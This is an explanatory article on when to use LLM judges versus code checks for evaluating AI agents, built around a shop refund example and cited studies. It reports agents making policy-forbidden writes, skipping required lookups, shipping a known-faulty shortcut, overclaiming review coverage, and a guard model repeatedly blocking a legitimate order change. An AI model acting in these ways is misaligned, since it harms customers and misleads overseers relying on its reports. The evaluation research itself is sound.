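# When to use an LLM as a judge: evaluating faithfulness, justification and responsiveness in AI agents

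## What an LLM judge is and what it is asked to judge

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate another model's output and return a verdict. Developers use judges to compare chatbots, test new versions of a system before release and monitor systems already in service. Many now also use them to evaluate AI agents, in which a language model carries out a task over several steps by calling software tools, reading the results and choosing what to do next.

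An LLM judge is useful because it can assess meaning. Whether a reply answers a customer's question is a semantic property, one that depends on what the text means. The same answer can be worded in thousands of ways, so no fixed rule about the form of the text can settle it. But the judge is itself a language model and can misread what it is given, so its verdicts need checking too.

### One run and four replies

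A judge evaluates a run, which is one complete attempt by an agent at a task, made up of the request, every tool call with its result, and the final reply. Other names are common. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, calls the attempt a "trial" and the full record of it a "transcript". It distinguishes both from the "outcome", which is the state of the environment at the end. If an agent tells a customer that a flight is booked, the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

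Take an online shop. On 2 April a customer asks whether opened headphones can go back and when the money will arrive. The agent looks up the order and the return policy. The shop delivered the headphones on 10 March, 23 days earlier, and accepts returns for 30 days after delivery. The price was $120. The shop keeps a 15% fee on opened items, here $18, and pays refunds within 10 working days. The agent checks eligibility, issues a refund of $102 and writes:

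> Yes, you can return the headphones. They arrived on 10 March, so you are within our 30-day return window. We keep a 15% fee on opened items, so I have refunded $102 of the $120 you paid. The money will reach you within 10 working days.

That reply is sound. Each variant below fails on one property and passes on the other two.

| Variant | Change to the sound reply |
|---|---|
| Unfaithful | The last sentence becomes "The money will reach you tomorrow." |
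| Unjustified | The second sentence becomes "You have been a loyal customer for six years, so we can accept them." |
| Unresponsive | The last sentence is missing. |

Faithfulness means that the evidence the agent had supports what it says. The agent's promise that the money would arrive tomorrow is unfaithful because the policy it had just read allows 10 working days. Researchers also use the word in a separate sense, for whether a model's stated reasoning shows how it really reached a decision.

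Justification is whether the agent's stated reasons are enough to support its decision under the rules that apply. In the loyalty reply, the claim is true because the customer's account does go back six years, and the decision is correct because the return is within the window. But the decision isn't justified by the reason given, because nothing in the policy makes loyalty a ground for accepting a return. An agent that applied the same reason to headphones delivered 50 days ago would give a refund the policy doesn't allow.

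A reply is responsive if it addresses every part of the request, even if what it says is false. The customer asked two things, and the "tomorrow" reply addresses both. The unresponsive variant answers only one, though accurately and with a good reason.

The agent takes the same actions in all four runs and leaves the shop's database in the same final state. The example resembles the retail tasks in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests customer-service agents. *τ-bench* compares the final database with the correct one and searches the replies for required strings, such as the amount of a refund. A similar check for "102" would pass all four replies. Yao and colleagues note that passing might be necessary but not sufficient, since an agent could issue a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation. Code is still the better tool for anything it can check,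 including the $102 figure.

### What goes into the prompt

A judge's prompt contains a question, the material to judge, any evidence the judge may rely on, and instructions for the form of the answer. For responsiveness in the headphones case, the material could be the customer's message and the final reply. The question could be, "Does the reply state both whether the return is possible and when the money will arrive?" A criterion is a written question like this, with stated conditions for each possible verdict, and several criteria form a rubric. A criterion's evidence base is the exact material the judge may read and rely on for that criterion. A faithfulness judge would also need the order record and the policy to detect that "tomorrow" is wrong.

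Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, models a call to a judge as a random mapping from inputs to a verdict. The inputs are the question, the response or responses, the prompt template and the settings, including the choice of model and the order of the responses. On this view the "judge" is the whole configuration, so results for one prompt do not automatically carry over to another prompt on the same model. When Yagubyan tried a second template with equivalent meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested.

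In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), for example, LLM judges examined customer-service and coding agent runs one step at a time. For each step, the judge received everything the agent had seen up to that point, the list of tools available to the agent, and the agent's output, but nothing from later steps. The judge then wrote a short critique, followed by a yes-or-no verdict on whether the step contained an error.

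An LLM judge can make many more mistakes when its prompt leaves out material it needs. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 graded answers to ten maths questions. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. GPT-4 is an old model by now, but any judge without the relevant facts has to rely on how plausible the answer looks.

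### The forms a verdict takes

Some judges return pass or fail on a single output, while others score it on a scale, such as one to five. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie.

A score on a scale is often less informative than it looks. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge has to give one score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together. Such a judge might give a 7 to both the "tomorrow" reply and the reply with no payment date, and a developer could not tell from the number which fault to fix. Even people rating a single property find levels difficult. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) studied sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Google's Gemini models. Its human raters' average agreement was 0.58 on a yes-or-no verdict and 0.21 on a 1–5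 severity score, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Pairwise comparison has a different problem because it forces the judge to choose. Yagubyan gave two small OpenAI models pairs of good answers. When the models scored the answers separately, the average gap was 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other, too small to be statistically significant overall. The same models still picked winners when they compared the answers in pairs. The winner also may not be good enough to send. A judge comparing the "tomorrow" reply with the loyalty reply might prefer one, but the shop should send neither.

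A pass-or-fail judgment of one run suits the headphones case best, because the shop needs to know whether the reply has the fault. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call such yes-or-no items atomic criteria. They distinguish them from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, and holistic judgments, which give one overall verdict.

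### How judges replaced word-overlap scores

Before 2023, the usual automatic metrics for generated text were ones such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases an output shares with a reference text written in advance. They penalise a correct answer that uses different words, and an open-ended request may have no single reference to compare with. In March 2023 Wang, Liang and colleagues, in *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?*, asked ChatGPT to score news summaries. Its scores had an average rank correlation of about 0.42 with human ratings, compared with 0.39 for the best specially trained metric and 0.19 for the simplest version of ROUGE. Three months later Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. An LLM judge also needed only a new prompt to take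 on a new task, and the method spread quickly.

### Counting a judge's errors

That 80% is raw agreement, the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. It can hide a great deal. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, describe a judge tested on 1,000 labelled responses, of which 83 contained a safety violation. Its results come to these counts:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
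|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 63 | 20 | 83 |
| No violation | 133 | 784 | 917 |
| Total | 196 | 804 | 1,000 |

Recall, the share of faulty items that the judge flags, is 63 of 83, or 76%. The false-alarm rate, the share of sound items that it flags, is 133 of 917, or 14.5%. Raw agreement is (63 + 784) / 1,000, or 84.7%. A judge that passed every item without reading it would have a higher raw agreement, 91.7%, but would catch none of the faulty items.

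Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960, and the first table in that paper, as *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* recounts, had two clinical psychologists sorting people into diagnostic categories. The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. In the table the judge flags 19.6% of items and the human labels mark 8.3% as violations. By chance both would say "violation" on 0.196 × 0.083 = 0.016 of the items and "no violation" on 0.804 × 0.917 = 0.737, so p_e is about 0.754. Kappa is then (0.847 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754), or 0.38. The judge that passes everything gets exactly 0.

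Researchers disagree about whether kappa should be the headline number. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 judges, recommends that it should. Collot and colleagues object that kappa changes with how rare the faults are, and that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true labels are known. On the same 1,000 items, their second judge had a recall of 57% and a false-alarm rate of 7.5%. It scored higher than the first judge on both raw agreement (89.5%) and kappa (which works out at 0.42). Yet it missed 16 more violations, in exchange for 64 fewer false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed fault does and who has to review the flags. Kappa combines the two kinds of error into one figure, so for pass-or-fail verdicts on agent runs, where faults may be rare, recall and the false-alarm rate are the numbers to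 report first. Because of these errors, a judge's raw count of faults also needs correcting. The first judge flagged 19.6% of the responses when 8.3% were faulty.

Recall is harder to measure than precision (the share of flags that are right), because someone has to look for faults in the runs that the judge passed. In *Counsel*, human annotators agreed with the strongest judge on about 88% of the error locations it flagged, and for about 65% they also accepted its explanation. But they reviewed only runs in which a judge had flagged something, and assessed only the flagged steps, so the 88% does not show how many errors the judges missed. Pisupati and colleagues acknowledge that this design favours precision over recall.

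### The same verdict and the right verdict

A judge is repeatable if it returns the same verdict when given the same input twice, and valid if that verdict is right. Repeatability is much easier to measure because it needs no human labels, which makes it a tempting substitute for validity.

An LLM judge's verdicts on real agent runs can be highly consistent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test on 774 runs in which an agent had left a review incomplete. A Claude Opus 4.8 judge assessed each run eight times, deciding whether the agent had admitted the gap, omitted it or claimed full coverage. All eight verdicts agreed in 705 runs (91.1%). In 43 of the other 69, the disagreement was over whether the agent had omitted the gap or claimed full coverage, which suggests that much of the inconsistency arose because those two categories are hard to tell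 apart.

Yagubyan found less stability with harder material. Over 50 trials per question, an average of 13.6% of pairwise verdicts went against the majority. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, and the order of the answers varied between trials, so the figure combines order effects with randomness. Stability also depends heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, attributes between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge, to the chosen temperature. Temperature barely affected how harshly each judge scored. Lowering it or averaging many calls makes scores more consistent but does not remove each judge's bias.

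Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, agreed with itself across repeats more than any other judge in their study (0.992 out of 1). But when they showed it pairs of answers in both orders, it preferred one position about 69% of the time, whereas an impartial judge would split evenly. On JudgeBench, a set of pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, it matched the label 64.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.289. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.875 on the same items with almost no position bias, yet ranking the judges by repeatability alone would have put Qwen first. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes a milder case with two other small models, in which the one that repeated its scores more often (97.3% against 92.3%) matched human ratings less well.

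A direct test of validity is to edit the output and check whether the verdict changes only when the meaning does. Changing "within 10 working days" to "in no more than 10 working days" should not change the faithfulness verdict on the headphones reply, but changing it to "tomorrow" should reverse it. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges with paired edits of this kind. Judges that met the paper's threshold for stability scored 0.945 on keeping a verdict when the meaning stayed the same, and 0.319 on changing it when the meaning changed.

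## Deciding which properties need a judge

Every verdict from an LLM judge costs a model call, and the developer has to find out how often the verdicts are wrong. A deterministic check is a test in code that makes no model call and always gives the same verdict on the same run. It costs almost nothing to run, so it should come first wherever it can settle the matter. Three questions, taken in order, sort most properties:

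1. Can code read the property from the recorded state, the order of the tool calls, their arguments or the format of the output? If so, use code.
2. Does the property have a part that code can check and a remainder that needs reading? If so, split it, and give a judge only the remainder.
3. Can informed people agree on the remainder from the material available? If not, neither code nor a judge will measure it well.

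For runs at the online shop, the answers come out like this:

| Property | What settles it | Use |
|---|---|---|
| The refund is $102 | The amount in the refund call, and the price and fee on record | Code |
| The agent checked eligibility before it issued the refund | The order of the tool calls | Code |
| The refund went to one of this customer's orders | The order number in the refund call | Code |
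| The reply is under 100 words and contains no card number | The form of the text | Code |
| The customer confirmed an order change before the agent made it | Whether a message came in between, and whether it means yes | Split |
| The agent searched before it wrote that the customer has no other orders | The search calls, and whether the reply makes that claim | Split |
| The stated reason justifies the refund | Which conditions the order meets, and which one the reply gives | Split |
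| The policy supports the paraphrase "in no more than 10 working days" | The meaning of both sentences | Judge |
| The reply answers both of the customer's questions | The meaning of the request and the reply | Judge |
| The reply is engaging | The reader's taste | Neither, until someone narrows the question |
| The stated reasons were the real ones | Nothing in the run | Neither |

Whether a property needs a judge depends largely on how the developer words it. Code can check "the refund is correct" if the property is written as the policy's formula, which sets the refund at the price less 15%. Checking that the customer confirmed a change takes both code and a judge. Code can fail the run if the customer sent no message between asking for the change and the call that made it. If there was a message, a judge has to decide whether a reply like "hmm, that seems a lot" counts as a yes.

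### Why matching names and numbers is not enough

Code can also compare the names and numbers in a reply with those in the evidence, but a match doesn't show that the evidence supports the reply. Suppose the shop's policy includes the sentence "Refunds above $500 need a manager's approval", and the agent writes "Refunds below $500 need a manager's approval". Both sentences mention the limit and the manager, and they share six of their seven words, but the policy doesn't support the agent's version. A correct paraphrase, "Anything over $500 has to go to a manager first", shares only the exact words "$500" and "a" with the original.

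A list of opposites would catch an answer that swaps "above" and "below". But the check would also have to accept "Refunds don't need a manager's approval until they pass $500", which is correct even though it contains a negation the policy lacks. Each such patch handles only the wording that somebody thought of.

An unmatched number doesn't prove a fault either. The agent could have told the customer that the fee was $18, which appears nowhere in the order record or the policy but is 15% of $120. Matching works when the reply must contain a specific string, such as the order number. Whether the evidence supports a sentence depends on what the sentence means, so checking that needs a judge.

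### Forbidden writes that judges passed

One reason to try code first is that judges can do badly on facts that are in the record. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 customer-service conversations in tau2-bench, the successor to *τ-bench*. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, acted as the agents on 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks. In many tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, so the agent should refuse.

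Im scored every run in four ways:

- The benchmark's own scoring compared the final database and the required actions with a reference answer.
- An LLM judge (GPT-4.1 mini) read the transcript, including the tool calls, and returned pass or fail.
- The same judge did this again with the policy document in its prompt.
- A simple rule compared two facts: whether the task called for a write, meaning a tool call that changes the database, and whether a write happened. If the two differed, the run failed.

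The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of the runs, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge was more lenient than the benchmark. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed.

To find out which was right, two people labelled 120 of the runs without seeing the automatic verdicts. They confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden write, such as cancelling a reservation against the policy. The rule passed none of these, but the judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy. The judge's prompt had left out the middle of long transcripts, so Im repeated the test with complete ones. The judge then passed 10 without the policy and 11 with it.

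Im also gave the complete transcripts to two stronger models. The last column below covers the 55 runs in which the annotators found nothing wrong.

| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
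| Rule | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge, caught every forbidden write once it had the policy, but it also failed 40 of the 55 correct runs, a false-alarm rate of 73%. The policy made the judge stricter but no better at telling correct runs from faulty ones. The benchmark's scoring also wrongly failed nine of the same runs.

The rule had a large advantage over the judges. It used the benchmark's reference answer to determine whether a write was due, and that answer already reflects how the policy applies to the customer's case. The judges had to work that out themselves. A live service may not have this information. Im suggests that a service could record whether a write should follow each type of request. That would not be enough for cancellations, where the right response depends on the booking. The service would have to put the policy's conditions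 into code, which is feasible for conditions such as fare class and timing because those fields are already in the database.

The rule also doesn't check what the agent wrote. The annotators found the decision whether to write wrong in 53 of the 120 runs, and the rule caught 24 of them. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent needed to write and did, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 34 of the 53. Going by the published counts, at least 16 of those must be runs that the rule missed. This is a good reason to use both, though Im did not test a combination.

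The sample had only 11 forbidden writes, all the judges came from one company, and the annotators were Im and a colleague. But the weaker judges' failure is too one-sided to be chance, and it persisted even when they had the policy and the whole transcript.

Im also tried a model as a guard in front of the database. Without a guard, 60 of 540 runs (11.1%) contained a forbidden write. In another 540 runs, GPT-4.1 mini reviewed each proposed write, could send it back for correction, and blocked it if the corrections failed. The guard did not significantly reduce the share of runs with a forbidden write. In one retail run, it rejected a legitimate order change five times, mostly because it found no confirmation that the order was still pending. Its prompt included only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order's status appeared at character 950. A line of code that read the status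 field would have shown whether the order was pending.

### Missing steps behind a correct result

Code can find some faults even when the final database is correct. An agent that skips a required lookup and guesses right can still get full marks on tau2-bench. *PolicyGuide* (2026) audited passing runs from that benchmark, using code to check whether the agent had made the lookups required by a fixed set of policy guards before each successful write. With a standard agent design, at least one required lookup was missing for 25.4% of the writes in the airline tasks and 47.6% in the retail tasks.

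At the headphones shop, this would be an agent that refunds $102 without opening the return policy. This customer gets the right amount, but the next one, whose item falls under a different fee, may not. Finding this doesn't require a judge, because the record shows the calls and their order. However, the check only establishes that the agent looked up the policy, and an agent can fetch a policy and then ignore it.

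### Code has bugs too

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared code with an LLM judge for evaluating agents that operate desktop software. Its benchmark has 1,000 tasks in 33 applications, and each application has a program that inspects its files, databases and settings. Human annotators decided whether the agent had succeeded on a sample of 120 tasks. The code matched the annotators' verdict on 113 tasks and the judge matched it on 95. The gap was smaller on the individual items in each task's checklist, where agreement was 97.3% for the code and 92.2% for the judge. It is wider for whole tasks because one wrong item can change the verdict on the task.

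The judge worked from screenshots. It read the log of the agent's actions, picked the steps that seemed relevant to each item, looked at the screenshots from those steps and could ask for more. In one example, the task was to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent spreadsheet cells, but the agent typed both words into one. This looks almost identical to the correct result on screen, though the difference is plain in the workbook file.

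The judge could not read the workbook and might have done better if it could, so the comparison is partly between kinds of evidence. The tasks also favoured code, because Wei and colleagues had set aside 17 generated tasks that code could not fully verify, such as those where success depended on whether an arrow in a diagram connected the right two boxes. Their result is good evidence that code does better on properties it can read, but it doesn't show how the two methods compare on other properties.

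The code needed a lot of debugging to reach its final accuracy. Wei and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of an LLM evaluator in 450 trial runs and found at least one disagreement in 159. The code was at fault in 76 of those. In one photo application, the check for a tag looked in a database file that no longer held the tags, so it failed four requirements the agent had met. The evaluator correctly passed all four. An automatic repair process fixed 68 of the 76 cases, and the code's agreement with people on the 120-task sample rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. The judge's figure was 95 of 120, or 79%, so more than half of the code's final lead came from the repairs.

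A deterministic check repeats its mistakes consistently, and nobody notices until something disagrees with it. Running a judge alongside new checks for a while and investigating each disagreement is an easy way to find these bugs. The judge can be useful for this even if it is wrong more often than the code.

### Splitting a property

Some recent systems are designed to split checks between code and an LLM. *Sapien* (2026) enforces policies on agents while they work. A policy specifies the permitted sequences of tool calls, and it can require an argument in a later call to match the result of an earlier one. Ordinary code enforces these rules. When a condition depends on meaning, the policy writer states it in plain language, and an LLM classifier decides only that condition.

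*KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, divides the work in a similar way. Rules check whether a message went to the right recipient, whether an order or alarm exists, whether the time falls in the permitted window, and whether the agent did something unsafe after the user had refused. A judge with a rubric assesses how well the result fits the user's preferences, how sensible the trade-offs are, and how well the agent communicated. For some tasks, the benchmark combines the two scores in a weighted average. A developer who wants to find faults should keep the scores separate, because averaging them lets a pleasant tone make up for points lost on the rules.

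#### Rules about evidence

The split can go further than it first appears. Whether an agent had good grounds for an answer seems to call for a reader, but Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, found several parts of the question that code can settle from a log of what the agent searched and opened:

- whether the agent used documents that the person it was acting for had no permission to see
- whether it used documents from after the date in the question
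- whether it searched the required places before answering that something did not exist
- whether the cause and effect it named are events that the log links, for example through a shared ticket number
- whether the documents it cited are among the valid evidence.

Flynt tested this on 96 questions about a simulated company with 72 people and nine information systems. One question was whether someone in human resources could have known about a design discussion. The agent answered yes, because this person had attended a meeting with the people involved. But the discussion was recorded only in meeting transcripts, which the human resources role could not open. The agent had also opened transcripts that were off limits, and the code counted seven violations.

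In another case, the agent answered that a page had never existed. The page did exist, but the agent had not opened it. Two LLM judges scored the answer 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1. They had seen only the question and the answer, which could not show that the agent never searched, so they missed the error mainly because they were not given the evidence they needed.

Flynt excludes style, persuasion, creativity and subjective quality from the framework, and does not try to assess hidden reasoning. The checks depend on a written contract that lists what the agent may see and where it must look. Software drafts the contract from a recorded run, and a person then corrects it. If the agent never used a system during that run, the draft will omit it, and the person has to notice the gap. The framework also needs a connector to the agent's software, because it can only check what the log contains.

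In Flynt's design, the agent has to submit its answer in fixed fields, such as true or false for whether a page exists, so that code can check it. The headphones agent could easily do something similar by choosing its reason for a refund from the conditions in the policy. Code would then check that condition against the order. A judge would still have to check whether the reply to the customer gives the same reason, but that is a much narrower question than whether the refund was justified.

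#### Turning claims into tests

A developer can write the checks in advance only if the tasks are similar enough. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) have language models write them for each run instead. Six model roles share the work, and ordinary code coordinates them:

1. One model breaks the agent's account of its work into separate claims.
2. Another turns the claims and the task into conditions to check. When it lists the conditions for the final result, it sees the task but not the agent's account, so the agent cannot lower the bar to something like "the provided tests pass".
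3. A critic looks for conditions that are missing or too strict.
4. Three more models propose a way to check each condition, run the check and review the evidence.
5. Code computes the verdict. If a check crashes or fails review, it counts as no evidence at all, and a result with no evidence beyond the agent's own log stays "unverified".

Sun and colleagues tested their system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, with five recorded runs for each task. In 36 tasks, some runs had passed and others had failed, so a verifier's ranking mattered. The system ranked a passing run first, or joint first, in 30 of the 36. A judge that scored the transcripts using the same model did this in 24. About three-quarters of the judge's scores were between 0.45 and 0.55, so tiny differences decided its rankings.

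Running code on more inputs can also expose faults that a fixed test suite misses. One task asked for a fast function to find a matrix's dominant eigenvalue λ and its eigenvector v, which must satisfy Av = λv to within rounding error. An agent's solution used a shortcut for two-by-two matrices that fails when the entries differ enormously in size. The solution got full marks on the benchmark's correctness tests, which tried one random matrix of each size. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the solution's output does not satisfy the equation. The agent's own stress test had turned up a similar failure, but the agent delivered the shortcut anyway.

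Deciding what to check and reviewing the evidence both still require interpretation, and four of the six misses came from these steps. In two, the system accepted a faulty run because its checks used the agent's own output as the ground truth. In two others, it rejected the only passing run because it read the task too literally. For example, it rejected one solution for importing *sys*, a basic module that comes with Python, because the task had named three other libraries. The last two misses involved checks that the system could not run.

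The process takes tens of minutes per run, while a judge's comparison takes seconds. It also needs something to execute or inspect. It is often worth the time for code or a data file. But no program can test whether "in no more than 10 working days" is a fair paraphrase of the shop's policy, so a judge given both sentences is the better tool.

### Whether people can agree

Anything left after the split goes to a judge only if people could settle it themselves. To test this, a developer can give two informed people the same material and see whether their verdicts match. If they don't, the judge has no stable answer to match, and its measured accuracy will mostly reflect whose labels the developer used.

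*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this varies by running 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, its collection of 20 datasets with human ratings of many different properties. The models are old now (GPT-4o is still one of the strongest in the 2025 version of the study), so the scores are out of date, but the differences between properties are still interesting. On the factual consistency of summaries, GPT-4o's kappa with the human labels was 0.72, and individual people reached 0.74 against the group's combined verdict. On one set of safety ratings, individual people reached only 0.27, and GPT-4o scored −0.24, worse than chance. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute the poor safety results partly to guardrails that made the models reluctant to give ratings. Every model's ratings of how engaging a text is correlated weakly with people's.

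Human agreement does not guarantee that a judge will do well. On the Inferential strategies dataset, people agreed perfectly, but GPT-4o reached 0.42. So a yes to the third question means a judge is worth trying, but the developer still has to test it on that property.

Newer models are much better, but their reliability still depends on what they have to judge. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 pairs of an output and a yes-or-no criterion. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria that a judge passes and the share of unmet criteria that it fails. The best scores were 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on coding-agent runs. The human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the top judges were about as accurate as a person.

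Several models did poorly on criteria about tool use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8% on planning criteria but 72.1% on tool-use criteria, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 81.8% on tool use. A judge has to find every relevant tool call in a record that averages 49,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). Code can list the calls exactly, so it should replace the judge for many of these criteria.

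Peng and colleagues also discarded about 6% of the criteria they had collected as ambiguous or impossible to verify. Some asked for a personal preference, some depended on information that nobody had supplied, and some required the "most up-to-date" information without specifying a source or date. The last type is easy to fix. If the criterion names the return policy in force on 2 April, for example, two people can check a reply against it and get the same answer.

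No similar fix lets a judge tell whether the agent's stated reasons were its real ones. The loyalty reply at the headphones shop gives six years of custom as the reason for accepting the return. The agent may have relied on that, or it may have checked the 30-day window and then written something friendlier. What the agent wrote and did during the run fits both explanations, so a judge would give a confident verdict that the evidence doesn't support. Running the agent again without the customer's history, to see whether it still accepts the return, could help. That would give evidence about how the agent tends to decide, but the reasons behind the first decision would remain unknown.

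Compliance with a whole policy document lies somewhere in between. Im's two annotators read the same airline and retail policies, but they agreed on whether the agent had complied in only 65% of the 120 runs, a kappa of 0.32. They met, decided that an agent had complied if it corrected its own mistake before the end of the conversation, and labelled the runs again. Agreement rose to 74%, but kappa was still only 0.31, because both annotators answered "compliant" more often, which also raised chance agreement. None of the four automatic evaluators matched the final labels better than always answering "compliant" would.

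The trouble comes at least partly from the question "Did the agent follow the policy?", which combines dozens of clauses, some exact and some open to interpretation, into one verdict. Im proposes turning each clause that allows it into a check on the recorded events, and keeping the clauses that need interpretation separate. For the shop, code would check the 30-day window and the 15% fee. A clause such as "treat long-standing customers generously" would stay out of the coded checks until the shop had decided what it requires.

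## Writing a criterion that settles the verdict

Suppose the shop asks a judge "Is this a good response?" about the headphones reply that promises the money tomorrow. One careful reader would fail it, because the customer will be back in two days asking where the money is. Another would pass it, because the refund is right, the reply answers both questions and the date is a small slip. Neither has misread anything. The question leaves each reader to decide:

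- which properties count
- how far strength in one makes up for weakness in another
- how bad a fault has to be before the reply fails
- what counts as evidence
- what to do when the evidence is missing.

An LLM judge has to fill the same gaps, and its verdict may not show how it filled them. *PReMISE* (2026) describes a rubric as a measurement specification, so changing the rubric changes what the judge measures, even if the model stays the same.

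Simply naming the property in the prompt helps. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) compared three prompts across eight sets of human ratings. When the prompt asked only about quality, GPT-4-Turbo's scores correlated with people's at 0.414. This rose to 0.468 when the prompt named a criterion, such as "logicality", and to 0.469 when it also defined the criterion and described every score. The full definitions added almost nothing, perhaps because GPT-4-Turbo already interpreted words like "fluency" much as the raters did, which wouldn't be true of a shop's own refund rules.

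### When a rubric supports a verdict

Even a rubric with precise criteria can leave the winner open. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give an example in which someone asks how to get to campus. Answer A suggests walking or the bus and compares them, while answer B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four criteria, each scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, but it doesn't specify their weights. Here are two possible sets:

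| Criterion | A | B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives two ways to travel | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Picks one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Has 12 words or fewer | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins 0.70 to 0.30 with the first weights and B wins by the same margin with the second, even though no one disputes any of the eight scores.

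To make this exact, let x_k be A's score minus B's on criterion k, and let w_k be the weight of that criterion, with all the weights adding up to 1. A's lead is then

lead = Σ w_k x_k

The rubric supports a verdict for A if this lead is positive under every weighting the rubric allows, and for B if it is always negative. In the travel example, the lead is 0.40 with the first weights and −0.40 with the second, so the rubric supports neither verdict. If a rubric allows any weights above zero, the winner must be better on at least one criterion and worse on none.

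A developer can get more verdicts by ruling out some weightings. The "tomorrow" reply is more responsive than the reply that leaves out the payment date, but less faithful, so neither wins if every weighting is allowed. If the shop states that faithfulness always weighs more than responsiveness, the undated reply wins. That is a policy decision, and anyone who disagrees with it can see where the shop made it.

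#### Judges that pick a winner anyway

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether judges decline to pick a winner when the rubric doesn't support one. It has 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks, such as saying which of two numbers is larger. The five criteria are correctness, completeness, format, length and use of a required word. In the most controlled test, the judge received the exact result of each comparison instead of the answers, along with a rule for turning the five results into a verdict. If each answer was ahead on at least one criterion, the judge had to return "underdetermined". The prompt prohibited weighting the criteria or going by the majority.

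Six open-weight models, run without reasoning, got all the other cases right but picked unsupported winners in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. Pan and colleagues then swapped the labels A and B. In 577 cases a model chose the same answer both times, and it was always the answer that was ahead on more criteria, as if the banned majority rule applied.

Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem. With reasoning switched on, three models broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts, and they still picked the right winner whenever there was one.

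But a judge can't use reasoning to work out a trade-off that nobody has stated. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, 200 conflicts to judge from the answers, each in both orders, for 400 cases in total. With the rule in the prompt, it never picked a winner. When the prompt asked for an overall assessment and left the trade-off unspecified, it picked one in 176 cases, although "underdetermined" was still an option. In 119 cases (29.8% of the 400), it picked a winner without stating the premise behind its choice. The output format also differed between the two conditions, so the wording of the rule may not explain the whole change.

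Picking a winner is a reasonable response to a request for an overall assessment, but those 119 verdicts look the same as verdicts the rubric supports. GPT-6.1-sol also picked a winner more often when the criteria were less evenly split. It did so in 5% of the conflicts with one criterion on each side, 66% of those with two against one, and 96% of those with four against one. If a judge counts criteria like this, the number of items about a property becomes its weight. A rubric with three items on tone and one on truth would favour tone, even if the developer didn't intend that.

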